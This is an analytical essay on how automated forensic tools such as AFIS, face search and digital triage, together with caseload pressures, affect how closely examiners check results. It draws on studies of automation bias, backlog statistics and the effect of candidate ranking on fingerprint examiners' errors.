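# Faster forensic tools and the pressure on examiners to accept automated results

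## What forensic tools do automatically and what is left to the examiner

Forensic examiners interpret traces such as fingerprints, face images, DNA, fired bullets and phone records for investigators, who are usually police officers. The examiners are responsible for the conclusions they draw, but software now does much of the work that comes before. It searches databases, sorts files and ranks possible matches far faster than a person can check the results, and an examiner who is short of time or training may accept them unchecked. How much this matters depends on which tasks the software does and which are left to the examiner.

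Fingerprint searches divide the work between software and an examiner. Suppose an officer photographs a smudged, partial print on a window frame after a burglary. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes how examiners usually handle a print left at a scene, called a latent print. An examiner first judges whether the print is good enough to search. If the police already suspect someone whose prints are on file, the examiner compares the two directly, and a match makes a search unnecessary. Otherwise the examiner uploads the print to an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS), turns it upright and may specify which finger to search for. Software, the examiner or both then mark the points where ridges end or split. AFIS compares the geometry of those points with the prints in its database, which can hold millions,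 and within seconds returns a candidate list, usually with the most similar prints first. The examiner typically compares the top 10 to 20 with the latent print and decides whether any of them came from the same finger.

That list is a first-pass output, which is what a tool returns before any person has checked it. It is easy to read too much into such a list, because the tool picks candidates whose prints resemble the latent print and can return a full list even when the person who touched the window has never given fingerprints to the police.

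### From the scene to the report

Other kinds of evidence go through much the same stages. *ISO 21043 Standards*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a voluntary international series that follows evidence from recovery through analysis and interpretation to reporting. To show where software enters, this section divides the process into five stages: examiners acquire an item, process it into usable form, search or classify it, compare or interpret what they find, and report. A second person may then verify the conclusion by examining the same evidence, and this verification is blind if that person does not know the first conclusion. The standards' vocabulary, as *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting* sets it out, allows analysis by instrument, by human perception or by both, and the part on interpretation (ISO, 2025) covers opinions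 from statistical models as well as from human judgement.

Software already does most of the processing. When police take a person's fingerprints for the database, AFIS usually encodes them with little or no human help. A fully rolled fingerprint can contain 40 to 100 ridge points, and a full set covers ten fingers and the palms, so few agencies would want to encode them by hand. Phones and computers can hardly be processed manually at all. Forensic programs extract the data, recover deleted files and convert artefacts (traces that software leaves on a device, such as a browser record) into readable form. Michelet, Breitinger and Horsman (2023), in *Automation for digital forensics*, observed that practitioners often have few purely manual tasks left.

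Forensic tools also automate some searching and classifying. A face search works much like a fingerprint search. In the ideal sequence that Courthouse Libraries BC, a Canadian law library, presents to lawyers, an algorithm picks candidates for a probe image, one person reviews them and another verifies the choice. On a seized computer, a program can compute a short code from each file's contents, look the code up in a list of known files, and set the file aside as harmless or flag it as relevant. Firearms laboratories can search image databases of cartridge cases.

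Forensic fields differ in how far they automate comparison and interpretation. Examiners still judge largely by eye whether a particular gun fired a bullet or cartridge case, the task that *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) examines. They also compare latent prints largely by eye. Clean sets of ten prints, by contrast, can go through a "lights-out" process from start to finish with nobody involved. When several people have contributed DNA to one sample, probabilistic genotyping software calculates how well the mixture fits with and without a given person's DNA. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (Swofford and Champod, 2021) points out that a person would struggle to derive this information at all, so the software's output is the only basis for it. A court has few options other than relying on that output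 or discounting it.

Until recently, examiners did most reporting manually. In 2023, Michelet and colleagues listed reporting and decision-making among the tasks that tools supported poorly. In *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence*, Osborne now lists drafting reports and summarising case information among the possible uses of AI in a laboratory.

GAO's *Forensic Technology* (2021), an assessment by the US Congress's audit office, describes a human reviewer assessing the output of fingerprint, face and DNA algorithms before investigators use it. According to *When algorithms testify*, current policies on AI in criminal justice reject fully autonomous decisions. But requiring a review does not determine how closely the reviewer looks. Osborne, who studies cognitive bias, warns that a scientist can approve an output without fully understanding it, which makes the oversight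 more symbolic than real.

### Saving effort, working as a partner, taking the lead

In *The Use of Technology in Human Expert Domains* (2010), the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin sorted uses of technology by how much the machine contributes. Some tools save effort on work the user could do by hand, as a calculator does with sums. Others work with the expert, each supplying something the other cannot, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis from an X-ray. In the remaining cases, the expert has a secondary role to the machine. Dror and Wertheim's *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011) gives the example of breath testing for alcohol, where the instrument more or less produces the result by itself.

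Automatic marking of ridge points on a clear print saves the examiner effort. An AFIS search seems closer to shared work, because no examiner could go through tens of millions of prints. Probabilistic genotyping comes close to doing the main part of the analysis. How much is left to the examiner also depends on how the examiner uses the tool. If an examiner glances at the top AFIS candidate and agrees, instead of working through all twenty, the software has in effect decided the result, whatever the written procedure requires.

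Swofford and Champod instead divide the work into six levels, which differ mainly in when the algorithm is used. Up to Level 2, the examiner forms an opinion first and uses any algorithm afterwards as a check. From Level 3, the algorithm's output comes before the opinion and becomes the main basis for it. At Level 5, no human is involved. They think Level 5 is practical for high-quality samples such as ten-prints, but not for partial, degraded latent prints.

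Ordinary latent print work sits at Level 0, "no algorithm", in this scheme, even when the candidates came from AFIS, because AFIS only finds the prints and the examiner evaluates them. This is a fair description of who signs the conclusion, but it is less useful for explaining how the examiner reached it. Dror and Mnookin argued that AFIS changes the examiner's task, since searching an enormous database is likely to turn up close non-matches, prints from different people that look very alike. Similarity that would be convincing in a suspect detectives had found by other means is weaker evidence in a candidate the software picked *for* being similar. Dror and Mnookin have the stronger argument here, because the examiner receives the first-pass output before starting the examination, and it can shape the examination even if it never appears in the report.

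### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of searching and judging for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who called it the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It can lead to commission errors, in which a person accepts a machine result that is wrong, and omission errors, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it.

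The usual forensic example of a commission error is the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom the FBI wrongly identified in 2004 as the source of a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* treats the case as a warning about both human expertise and AI. Dror and Wertheim note that the two prints were remarkably similar, and that it took the power of AFIS to find such a similar print. The example is imperfect because AFIS offered Mayfield as a candidate, not a declared match, and the examiners compared the prints before reaching the wrong answer. The case shows that examiners accepted a wrong candidate from a machine, but not that they accepted him *because* a machine had proposed him.

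Omission errors are harder to notice. Suppose the burglar's prints are in the database, but an officer took them when the burglar had a fresh burn or a bandaged finger. AFIS may then leave the right person off the list. The examiner correctly rejects every candidate, records "no hit" and closes the search. Gibb and Riemen explain that examiners can guard against this by marking the print differently and searching again, but this takes time and nothing on the screen prompts them to do it. In their illustration, an agency that searches 10,000 prints a year with a system 3 percentage points less accurate than another would fail to recognise 300 more people.

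Contextual bias is different, although it can push an examiner toward the same mistake. It comes from information about the case that should have no bearing on the comparison. An examiner may need to know what surface a print was on and how someone made it visible, but a suspect's alibi or criminal record doesn't help in comparing ridges. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an early study by Dror and Charlton that involved no advice from a machine. Fingerprint examiners in that study changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

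The same 2025 paper reports an experiment that tested the two biases separately on 149 lay volunteers, not examiners. In one task, the researchers gave each candidate face a random confidence score, supposedly from the software. In the other, they attached random biographical details, such as convictions for similar crimes. Both the scores and the details changed which face the volunteers rated as most like the perpetrator's.

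Real face search systems often display a score and a personal history together, so one screen can expose an examiner to both biases. Laboratories have to handle the two differently. A manager can withhold a confession from a fingerprint examiner, who does not need it to compare prints. An examiner comparing faces has to see the candidates, although the laboratory can hide their scores and ranks.

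### When accepting the result is reasonable

Relying on an automated result is reasonable when the tool is accurate on that kind of item and checking would find too few errors to justify the effort. People use AFIS because it works, and an examiner who redid everything by hand would finish very few cases.

A little arithmetic makes the condition exact. Let *p* be the chance that the tool is wrong on this kind of item, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the harm the error would do and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

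*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a hypothetical tool errs on 1 in 1,000 clear prints and 1 in 20 smudged ones, and a ten-minute check catches 80% of its errors. A thousand checks would take about 167 hours and catch, on average, 40 errors on smudged prints, or about one every four hours, but less than one on clear prints. An examiner with 167 hours should therefore spend most of them on the smudged prints.

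Each of these quantities is a problem in practice. The harm *L* can be a wrongful arrest, which justifies a lot of checking, but the suspect bears that harm while the laboratory pays for the check. Nobody can take *d* for granted, because people also make mistakes. Scurich and Albright discuss a recent proficiency test in which firearms examiners' false-positive rate was nearly 20%. Examiners also seldom know *p* for the item they are examining. Gibb and Riemen cite a benchmark in which the best system missed 1.97% of left index fingers when it searched a database of 100,000 people, but that figure can't be used to estimate the miss rate for a smudged partial thumbprint from a window frame.

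Accepting automated results does harm when examiners accept them just as readily however reliable the tool is. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* illustrates the stakes, though its participants were prescribing medicines rather than examining evidence. Compared with no computer support, correct alerts cut their errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%.

Examiners can err by rejecting correct automated results as well as by accepting wrong ones. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) gave participants the answers of a simulated face recognition system while they judged pairs of faces. The answers improved participants' performance, but they remained less accurate than the system alone. They often accepted its errors, even on pairs that most people find easy, and overruled many of its correct answers. Forensic experts may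 lean toward overruling. Swofford and Champod found the profession reluctant to use statistical algorithms at all, and say that practitioners who had the chance tended to set the output aside in favour of their own judgement. Examiners may distrust a program that puts a number on their conclusion but still rely without much thought on the one that chose which prints they saw.

### How to tell how closely someone looked

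Depth of examination is the amount of checking an examiner does. Researchers can measure it by the time the examiner spends, the number of candidates or files they open, the ridge points they mark, or the sources they consult, such as the raw data behind a line in a timeline. Software can log most of this without interrupting the examiner.

Time is the easiest measure to record, but probably also the easiest to misread. A comparison may take longer because the examiner was careful, the print was difficult, or a telephone call interrupted the work. In Dror and Wertheim's study, examiners had to press extra buttons to submit each batch after the last candidate, which inflated the time recorded for the print at the bottom of the list. Counts of files or features can also mislead, since a person can open a file without reading it.

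All of these describe the process, not whether the conclusion was right. To measure accuracy, researchers need items whose true source they know, and these are rarely available in casework.

A change in how an examiner compares prints need not change the conclusion. If an examiner adds up the evidence for and against a match until the total passes some threshold, a candidate's place on the list may shift the total slightly or help it reach the threshold sooner. When two prints plainly differ, the shift is too small to change the answer, but the examiner reaches it sooner. With a borderline print, the same shift can reverse the answer. Dror and Wertheim found a similar pattern among 23 working examiners, who spent longer on the correct print when it was first on the list but got it wrong no less often overall. Its position affected errors mainly when the comparison was quick.

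## How caseload, staffing and targets set the time for each examination

Caseload, staffing and deadlines largely fix in advance how long an examiner can spend on a fingerprint or a phone. Most of the evidence on this comes from official counts, inspectors' interviews and laboratory managers' recollections. It covers queues, staff numbers and turnaround times, but rarely how long an examiner spent looking at an item or whether the conclusion was right.

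### What counts as a backlog

Brooks (2023), in *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020*, gives the results of the most recent national census of US crime laboratories, which covers 2020. The National Institute of Justice's *Census of Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories* (2024) reports that 293 of the 326 eligible laboratories and laboratory systems answered at least some of the questions. The census counts requests, and one burglary can produce separate requests for fingerprints and DNA. A request is backlogged if the laboratory has not completed it and reported back within 30 days. Laboratories had about 710,900 backlogged requests at the end of 2020, compared with 570,100 in 2014 and 895,500 in 2009. Some laboratories had suspended work during the pandemic, which partly explains the rise since 2014.

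That total includes many drug tests and DNA database samples. The numbers are more mixed for the kinds of examination discussed here. The last column below is calculated from Brooks's figures.

| Type of work | Requests received, 2014 and 2020 | Backlog at year end, 2014 and 2020 | Backlog as a share of the year's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent prints | 295,000; 180,000 | 69,400; 43,900 | 24%; 24% |
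| Firearms and toolmarks | 154,000; 225,000 | 51,100; 101,000 | 33%; 45% |
| Forensic biology casework | 333,000; 339,000 | 107,800; 126,100 | 32%; 37% |
| Digital evidence | 25,000; 27,000 | 7,800; 1,900 | 31%; 7% |

Fingerprint units cut their backlog by 37%, but this is weak evidence of progress because requests fell by slightly more. Firearms units received almost 50% more requests, and their backlog nearly doubled. The digital figure is the most encouraging but probably the least representative, because fewer than a quarter of the laboratories examined digital evidence, and the count excludes police departments that examine phones in their own units.

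The same laboratories employed the equivalent of 15,620 full-time staff, of whom about 62% were analysts or examiners, some still in training. They had 1,530 vacancies, or roughly one post in eleven. During the year they hired about 1,210 people and lost 1,120, a net gain of about 90.

*An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics* (2022), a report by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, counts all devices waiting in police digital forensic units, including those that have waited less than 30 days. About 19,000 devices were waiting in June 2020 and about 25,000 in August 2022. Few forces knew how many more devices officers had seized but not yet sent to the units.

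Three years later, forces still disagreed about when the wait begins. In evidence for the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic science* (2025), Jayne Meir, the deputy chief constable who leads on digital forensics for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said that a phone may reach the unit weeks or even months after an officer seizes it. Forces asked for the number waiting "may be counting things at a different stage", she said. She estimated that the number had stayed about the same since 2022.

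The committee's February 2026 report, *Rebuilding forensic science for criminal justice*, put the backlog at over 20,000 devices, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords committee concerned over digital forensics backlog*. ITV News' *'Reporting the case is my biggest regret'* (2026) described that number as near constant since 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the inspectorate's figure of a 32% rise in two years. Different counting methods may explain the discrepancy, but nobody can check, because the policing minister, Sarah Jones, told the committee that the government did not know "how many delays there are".

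A laboratory can also clear a backlog under one definition and still have one under another. In August 2026, Forensic's *Arkansas Crime Lab Eliminates Digital Evidence Backlog* reported that the state laboratory had assigned every mobile phone case and that no case dated from before March. That was an improvement on waits of several months. But on 18 June, the date of the count, an unfinished case from March would have been well past the census's 30-day threshold.

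### An invented example

In a made-up example, a digital forensic unit has five examiners, each with 120 hours a month for casework, and receives 60 cases a month. Examiners spend four hours on each case connecting devices, waiting for the software, exporting files and filling in forms. They have the remaining time to review what the tool found.

Review hours per case = (examiners × monthly hours) / cases − handling hours per case

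Review time per case is then (5 × 120) / 60 − 4, or 6 hours. Suppose the unit buys a tool that cuts handling from 4 hours to 1. If it still receives 60 cases, review time rises to 9 hours per case. If the caseload doubles to 120, review time falls to 4 hours, a third less than before the purchase. Review time is back at 6 hours when 600 / *cases* − 1 = 6, which is at about 86 cases.

More generally, the caseload can grow by the handling time saved, divided by the sum of the old review time and the new handling time, before review gets shorter. In this example, that is 3 / (6 + 1), or 43%. Whether a fast tool makes examinations more or less thorough therefore depends on how the saved hours are used. Examiners may use them for review, managers may assign more cases, or the police may send in more devices.

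Review gets only the time left after other work, so any loss of staff also comes out of review time. If one of the five examiners resigns before the tool arrives, the unit loses a fifth of its hours but a third of its review time, which drops from six hours to four. A new recruit does not restore that time at once. *Making a Case for Effective Latent Print Casework Metrics*, a 2017 article for fingerprint examiners by Kiebuzinski, Hicklin and Taylor, quotes one manager who put the productivity lost to turnover at 10–20% during the training period.

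The formula treats all cases as equal in size, which makes current workloads look lighter than they are. HMICFRS noted that a smartphone stored 16 gigabytes on average in 2013, while by 2022 phones could hold 128. Six hours of review allows about 22 minutes per gigabyte on the older phone and less than three on a full newer one. An examiner with so little time per gigabyte has to rely on the software to choose what to read, even if the number of cases has not changed.

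### Where the saved hours went

Greater Manchester Police tried something close to the invented tool. Over 12 months, the force and a national programme called Transforming Forensics developed an automated process for examining devices in child sexual exploitation cases, and the force halved its examination time during the pilot. HMICFRS took this as clear evidence that automation could reduce backlogs, and it probably could. But the busiest version of the invented unit would also report half the time, because it went from ten hours a case to five by cutting three hours of handling and two of review. To tell how much of the saving came from less routine handling and how much from less scrutiny, the force would have to record the two separately. The tool in this pilot did deliberately replace some human viewing, because staff no longer had to look at some of the abusive images.

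National figures suggest that growth in the number of seized devices and the data they hold has offset much of the benefit of automation. Meir told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that around a third of forces now use automation to review and sort digital material, yet the queue is about as long as it was in 2022. She reasonably regarded a stable queue as some improvement, since police seize more devices each year and each device holds more data. But without separate figures for forces that automated and those that did not, it is unclear whether the tools prevented a much longer queue or made little difference.

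Fingerprint managers thought that faster tools themselves attract work. One told Kiebuzinski and colleagues that the number of latent prints per case had risen over the years, partly because the proportion that examiners could search through AFIS had "skyrocketed". A count of cases or requests would not show this increase. A unit can report fewer requests, as American units did between 2014 and 2020, while its examiners compare more prints for each one. In digital work, HMICFRS linked growing demand to a slightly different cause, investigators' increasing awareness of what devices can yield. Finding useful evidence encourages investigators to make further requests, whether the tool is fast or slow.

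Another manager described how the laboratory, faced with a large backlog, worked out what its examiners gained from looking at all 20 candidates on an AFIS list, then told them to look at only the top 10. The hit rate per search dropped a little, but the total number of hits rose substantially because examiners completed many more searches.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the top ten candidates produce 20 hits in every 100 searches and the next ten produce one more. With time for 2,000 comparisons, a unit can run 100 searches to the twentieth candidate and get 21 hits, or 200 searches to the tenth and get 40. The second policy misses two people whom the longer search would have found, but finds 20 whose prints would otherwise have stayed in the queue. This laboratory likewise examined fewer candidates per search and, by its own account, solved more cases. Its policy also made some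 omission errors unavoidable, since even a careful examiner would no longer reach candidate 14.

Laboratories have also shortened queues by controlling what comes in. Bedfordshire Police appointed a senior leader, invested in technology and had specially trained investigators agree with the digital forensic unit on which devices to examine first. The force could show lower demand, shorter examinations and a smaller backlog. At the City of London Police, a supervisor agrees the stages of submission with prosecutors, who have since asked for less. Arkansas credited extra staff and workflow changes. None of these reforms isolates the effect of software, but they all aim to change the number of cases or staff in the formula rather than the hours per case.

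### Work that moves away from the examiner

Triage means sorting devices before anyone examines them fully, and police officers do much of it. In many British police stations, an officer can plug a phone into a kiosk, a terminal that previews the contents and copies some of them. Digital forensic units carry out fuller extractions and reserve the most specialised work for broken, encrypted or otherwise difficult devices. Kiosks greatly reduce the units' workload and can give an officer information within an hour that would otherwise take months to get.

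According to HMICFRS, kiosk examinations are generally the least reliable kind, and no single extraction system guarantees recovery of everything on a device. Officers usually ran the kiosks on top of another job, sometimes with so little supervision that people described the arrangement to inspectors as "the wild west". Many forces could not say how many trained operators they had or how many devices were waiting. The inspectors visited eight forces, so their findings are stronger evidence that the problem existed than of how common it was.

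By December 2025 the units were working through accreditation, but nobody accredited the work officers did on phones at suspects' homes or at kiosks. Meir said the police were working on a framework for this and that training would have to support it. Meir wanted a pragmatic approach because so many officers and staff do this work.

Examiners can inherit omission errors from triage when it wrongly excludes a device. For example, a kiosk preview of a suspect's second phone might show nothing of interest because the relevant messages are in an app that the kiosk can't read, so the officer doesn't submit the phone. The examiner may then check every item from the first phone carefully and still give an incomplete account of the suspect's communications, without knowing that the officer left out a second phone.

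Lord Burnett, a former Lord Chief Justice sitting with the committee, asked whether the search for criminal material also covered material that helps the suspect. Meir replied "Absolutely" and explained that the triage tools first separate devices with material of interest from those without, and that everything remains available. Somebody still needs time to look through it for anything that helps the suspect.

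Automation also changes who reviews a tool's output. Some forces have put extracted images on a virtual platform, so investigators no longer have to book a slot in the forensic unit to see them. This removes a frustrating delay, but it also means that an investigator, who already has a theory of the case, may be the first and sometimes the only person to review the output. Other police departments had bought their own examination equipment and used it without expert control or accreditation.

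### Deadlines, and an officer who needs a name

A turnaround target usually sets a date for either the start or the end of an examination. British police forces give each device a priority grade, such as high, medium or low, and set a start date to match. HMICFRS found that some forces began on low-priority devices within days, while others scheduled comparable ones for up to 18 months later. The American 30-day threshold applies to the end of the examination. An examiner with a doubtful result on day 28 can either report it on time or investigate it and add to the backlog. A start target puts less direct pressure on the examiner, since work on the next device can begin only when the examiner stops work on the current one. Neither kind of target measures how many items the examiner opened.

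Gibb and Riemen, who write from experience of police fingerprint work in the Netherlands, describe how such targets reach the examiner. Senior officers outside the fingerprint unit want crimes solved faster and press for shorter turnaround. Managers turn this into a number of cases per day, and the quality of the searches can suffer. Examiners also face personal pressure, as when a colleague passing on a print for verification mentions that they promised the investigator a result before lunch, or that "the investigating officer needs a name ASAP". Examiners may also want to help and to belong to the unit that solved the case.

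Under these conditions, the first candidate on the screen is attractive because it leads to a file with a name. A "no hit" means marking the print again, searching again and disappointing someone. This explanation is plausible and fits what is known about how people work, but Gibb and Riemen offer it as practitioners' knowledge and do not measure how often hurried examiners accept a wrong candidate.

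Some laboratories report in two steps when investigators want results quickly. *Latent print comparison and examiner conclusions* (Gardner, Kelley and Neuman, 2021) covers a year of casework in one large American laboratory, which passed on preliminary AFIS associations as investigative leads. Examiners judged about 45% of prints good enough to enter into AFIS, and 22% of the entries led to potential identifications. A lead lets the detective continue the case while the laboratory completes its work. The risk is that the detective meanwhile finds other evidence against the same person and a later examiner hears about it.

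Output figures add a less obvious pressure. The managers described by Kiebuzinski and colleagues used monthly statistics to decide who could work overtime or take on a research project. One noticed that weaker performers improved simply because they knew someone was collecting data, and that the backlog was now falling quickly. Those examiners may have wasted less time, but they may also have checked less, and a manager couldn't tell the difference from a count of finished cases.

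Another laboratory found that its examiners with the highest AFIS hit rates often achieved them by searching only the best prints. Judging examiners by any single measure encourages this kind of shortcut. If the measure is the number of searches, for example, they can raise it by spending less time on each.

Funding is tied to output more loosely. American laboratories had an average budget of $620 per request in 2020, according to Brooks. The managers in Kiebuzinski's study used their workload data to argue for more posts and better salaries, and one succeeded by showing that the caseload exceeded what an already efficient staff could do. So output figures can lead to more time for examiners as well as less. In England and Wales, the chief constable responsible for forensics told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that buying services nationally makes it easier to manage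 suppliers on performance and turnaround. A committee member complained of a "race to the bottom on price" among private laboratories. The police's purchasing company replied that it had since standardised prices and allowed them to rise.

The effect on examiners' stress is less clear. Gibb and Riemen list stress, fatigue and lost concentration at the end of the day among the causes of error, and note that even one absent examiner can disrupt a unit, but they give no figures. The American census found that about 89% of laboratories offered help with behaviour or stress management, and 74% offered support after traumatic events. These figures suggest that laboratories recognise the problem, but they cannot show how many examiners are under strain, or whether those who are accept a machine's answer more readily.

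### The case for going faster

HMICFRS documented serious harm from slow examinations. One girl was seven when she was raped and nine by the time the digital evidence came back and police could charge the suspect. One force graded a device as low priority and found evidence of child abuse on it months later. One officer had to attend eight bail hearings because of forensic delays. Magistrates sometimes refused to extend bail, which released high-risk suspects without restrictions. Victims went without their phones for months, and some gave up on the prosecution.

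The inspectorate reported that the number of cases in which victims withdrew support rose from 189,737 in 2017 to 256,689 in 2021. It said digital delays might have contributed but could not be shown to be the sole cause. Suspects also wait, and some are innocent. If a person on bail has a message on their phone that would clear them, a quick, fairly shallow examination this month may help them more than a thorough one next year.

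Vendors emphasise speed. Forensic Focus' *From Hours To Minutes* (2026), a case study by the software company Detego, presents its tool as a way for the City of Johannesburg to find evidence faster and examine more devices without going back to the laboratory. Magnet Forensics' *Clearing the path to justice* (2026) surveyed more than 300 public-sector staff about where investigations slow down. The headline result, according to Forensic Focus' *New Magnet Forensics Report Highlights Challenges Shaping Public Sector Digital Investigations* (2026), was that 80% of digital investigators had struggled to get at evidence they believed existed. Both companies sell products meant to solve the problems they describe. Detego counts examining more devices as a success, as in the 120-case version of the invented example, where the saved hours go to volume.

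There is a good argument even for the 120-case version. Before the tool, the unit spent 360 hours a month on review, six for each of 60 cases. With the tool, it spends 480 hours, four for each of 120 cases. If the extra 60 cases would otherwise have gone unexamined, they now get four hours each, and the unit as a whole examines more evidence than before. The Greater Manchester pilot, which has the advantage of coming from an inspectorate rather than a vendor, supports the claim that such savings are possible.

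The argument is weakest for the cases that needed the full six hours. An average of four does no harm if examiners can spend one hour on a simple phone and ten on a difficult one. The Dutch national police try to do something similar with fingerprints. They set the effort for each print by its value as evidence, so a mark in blood in the hallway gets more work than one on the inside of the apartment door. Before starting their most laborious procedure, which brings in three more examiners, they ask the investigating unit whether it still needs the answer. Often it doesn't, because other prints have already identified the same person.

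A manager can also decide how much review each case should get before deciding how many cases to accept. With the new tool, the hypothetical unit could take 85 cases a month instead of 60 and still give each one six hours, though the police might like it to clear 120.

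## How ranked candidate lists and match scores steer examiners

An examiner with an hour for a fingerprint search has to divide that time among ten or twenty candidates, and usually starts with the one the software ranked first. Researchers have measured how this order affects the time working examiners spend on each candidate and the errors they make. There is less evidence on the effect of match scores, and some of it comes from lay volunteers who compared faces.

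### How a search produces a ranking

To search for a print, AFIS first stores the print's marked ridge points and other features in a template, a small file it can compare with the templates in the database. It scores each comparison for similarity and lists the candidates with the highest scores, even if those scores are low.

NIST's *Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology (ELFT)* (2026) includes results for a program from Innovatrics, which NIST finished testing on 27 July 2026. The program took about six seconds to encode a typical latent print. A typical search of about 1.6 million people's prints took just over three hours, but NIST limited each search to one processor core, and agencies get answers much sooner by using many.

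Examiners' marks added little in this test. With the image alone, the program failed to rank the right finger first for 0.7% of 285 FBI prints, and adding the examiners' marks did not change that figure. With the marks alone, it failed for 21%. The FBI already knew the source of these prints, so the result may not hold for a bad smudge on which an examiner can see ridges that the software can't detect. *Next Generation Identification system* (Tom, Knorr and Davis, 2022) describes the FBI Laboratory's own tests of different encoding methods for casework.

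A similarity score has meaning only within the program that produced it, and it is not a probability. In one of Dror and Wertheim's experiments, true matches in their original order averaged about 2,900 points, while Innovatrics scores run into the millions. Scores can still help show whether the right person is on the list. When NIST searched for Department of Defense prints in a database without the right person, the first candidate scored above about 2.2 million in 1% of searches. A candidate above that score therefore deserves more attention than one far below it, even if both are first on their lists.

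### Why examiners trust the first candidate

Examiners often have good reason to trust the top candidate. The table gives the NIST results for the Innovatrics program on three sets of prints, all from searches where the right person was in the database.

| Prints searched | Number | Right answer not in first place | Not in the first 10 | Not in the first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI prints from solved cases | 516 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
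| Department of Defense prints | 5,257 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Prints from a US fingerprint-capture competition | 2,272 | 25.1% | 22.9% | 21.5% |

When the program found the right person, it ranked them first about 99% of the time on the Department of Defense prints and 95% of the time on the competition prints. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 searches like those on the Department of Defense prints, and its examiners compare ten candidates each time. The top-ranked candidates yield 9,699 hits. The other nine on each list yield 48 more but require 90,000 comparisons, or 1,875 for each hit. An examiner with this experience will expect few hits from lower-ranked candidates.

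The program was much less reliable on the competition prints, even though certified examiners had judged all of them suitable for an automated search. The FBI set may also overstate the software's accuracy, because it contains only prints that somebody managed to match. Biometric Update's *Idemia emphasizes speed advantage in latest NIST ELFT fingerprint evaluation* (2026) quotes first-place hit rates of 98.6% from Innovatrics and 98.2% from its competitor ROC, for tests earlier in the year. An examiner can't assume that such a rate applies to the smudged print they are working on.

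Programs also differ in accuracy. *Friction Ridge Technology Evaluations at NIST* (Fiumara, 2025) compared programs from 12 developers on the Department of Defense prints. Seven put the right person first more than 90% of the time, and the weakest did so 14% of the time. The Japanese company NEC improved from 59% in its first submission to 90% in its latest, so an examiner may trust or distrust a program because of how an older version performed.

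Dror and Wertheim point out that in most real searches, the right person is not on the candidate list. The list still has a first candidate, and an examiner can't learn how often that candidate is the wrong person in real searches from accuracy figures based on tests in which the right person is always present.

### Moving the true match up and down the list

Dror and Wertheim tested what examiners do when the ranking is wrong. Their 23 participants were experienced latent print examiners who did casework in forensic laboratories, and 11 held a professional certificate. The examiners used a remote examination program that let the researchers alter the lists, and they thought they were doing ordinary casework. This is the study's greatest strength, because people who know they are being tested for bias may work differently.

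The researchers chose 160 latent prints of medium or low quality and searched for each in a database of just over 3,000 people. Half the searches produced lists of 10 candidates and half lists of 20. The researchers made five versions of each list. They left the true match out of one version and placed it first, near the top (second or third), low down (eighth or fifteenth) or last in the others. Different examiners received different versions, so the researchers could compare decisions about the same two prints at different positions on the list. Each examiner had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, which came to 2,400 comparisons per person and 55,200 in all.

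The true match was on about half of the lists (1,832 of 3,680), which is high for casework. In the laboratory that Gardner and colleagues studied, about 22% of AFIS entries led to a potential identification.

Examiners missed 27.4% of the true matches, either by excluding the right finger or by calling the comparison inconclusive. They missed 26.2% when the true match was first on the list, 28.3% when it was near the top, 31.3% when it was low down and 26.3% when it was last. These differences were not statistically significant. With only about 460 true matches in each position, a gap of five percentage points could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

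Position had a clearer effect on time. Examiners spent significantly longer on the true match when it was first than when the same print was anywhere else, even though extra button presses inflated the recorded time for the last position. Dror and Wertheim suggest that examiners expected less from lower candidates and gave them less effort. A more mundane possibility is that examiners do much of the work of getting to know the latent print while looking at the first candidate, so the time recorded there includes work that benefits every later comparison.

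### What the error model implies

Examiners who made a comparison quickly were more likely to miss a true match. To see whether this depended on position, Dror and Wertheim fitted a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Their model is

log-odds of error = 1.9745 − 1.3498 × *Top* − 0.5884 × ln(*t*) + 0.2771 × *Top* × ln(*t*).

Here *t* is the time spent on the comparison, ln is the natural logarithm, and *Top* is 1 if the true match is first and 0 if it is lower. A log-odds value *x* corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

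At *t* = 30, ln(*t*) is about 3.40. When the true match is lower in the list, the log-odds of error are 1.9745 − 0.5884 × 3.40, or about −0.03, a 49% chance. When it is in first place, they are 0.6247 − 0.3113 × 3.40, or about −0.43, a 39% chance. The same calculation for other times gives the following estimates.

| Comparison time, *t* | Chance of missing a true match lower in the list | Chance of missing a true match in first place |
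|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 48% |
| 30 | 49% | 39% |
| 60 | 39% | 34% |
| 120 | 30% | 30% |
| 300 | 20% | 24% |

Dror and Wertheim do not give the unit of *t*, but it is almost certainly seconds. In their third experiment, the fitted baseline time for a comparison is about 218, and 218 seconds, or roughly three and a half minutes, is believable. Nobody could compare two fingerprints in 218 milliseconds, and 218 minutes, more than three and a half hours, is implausibly long.

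On this reading, a candidate's position in the list matters a good deal in a 30-second comparison and hardly at all after two minutes. The two estimates cross at about 130 seconds, after which the model predicts that examiners do slightly worse on the first candidate. That reversal may well result from fitting a simple curve to the data.

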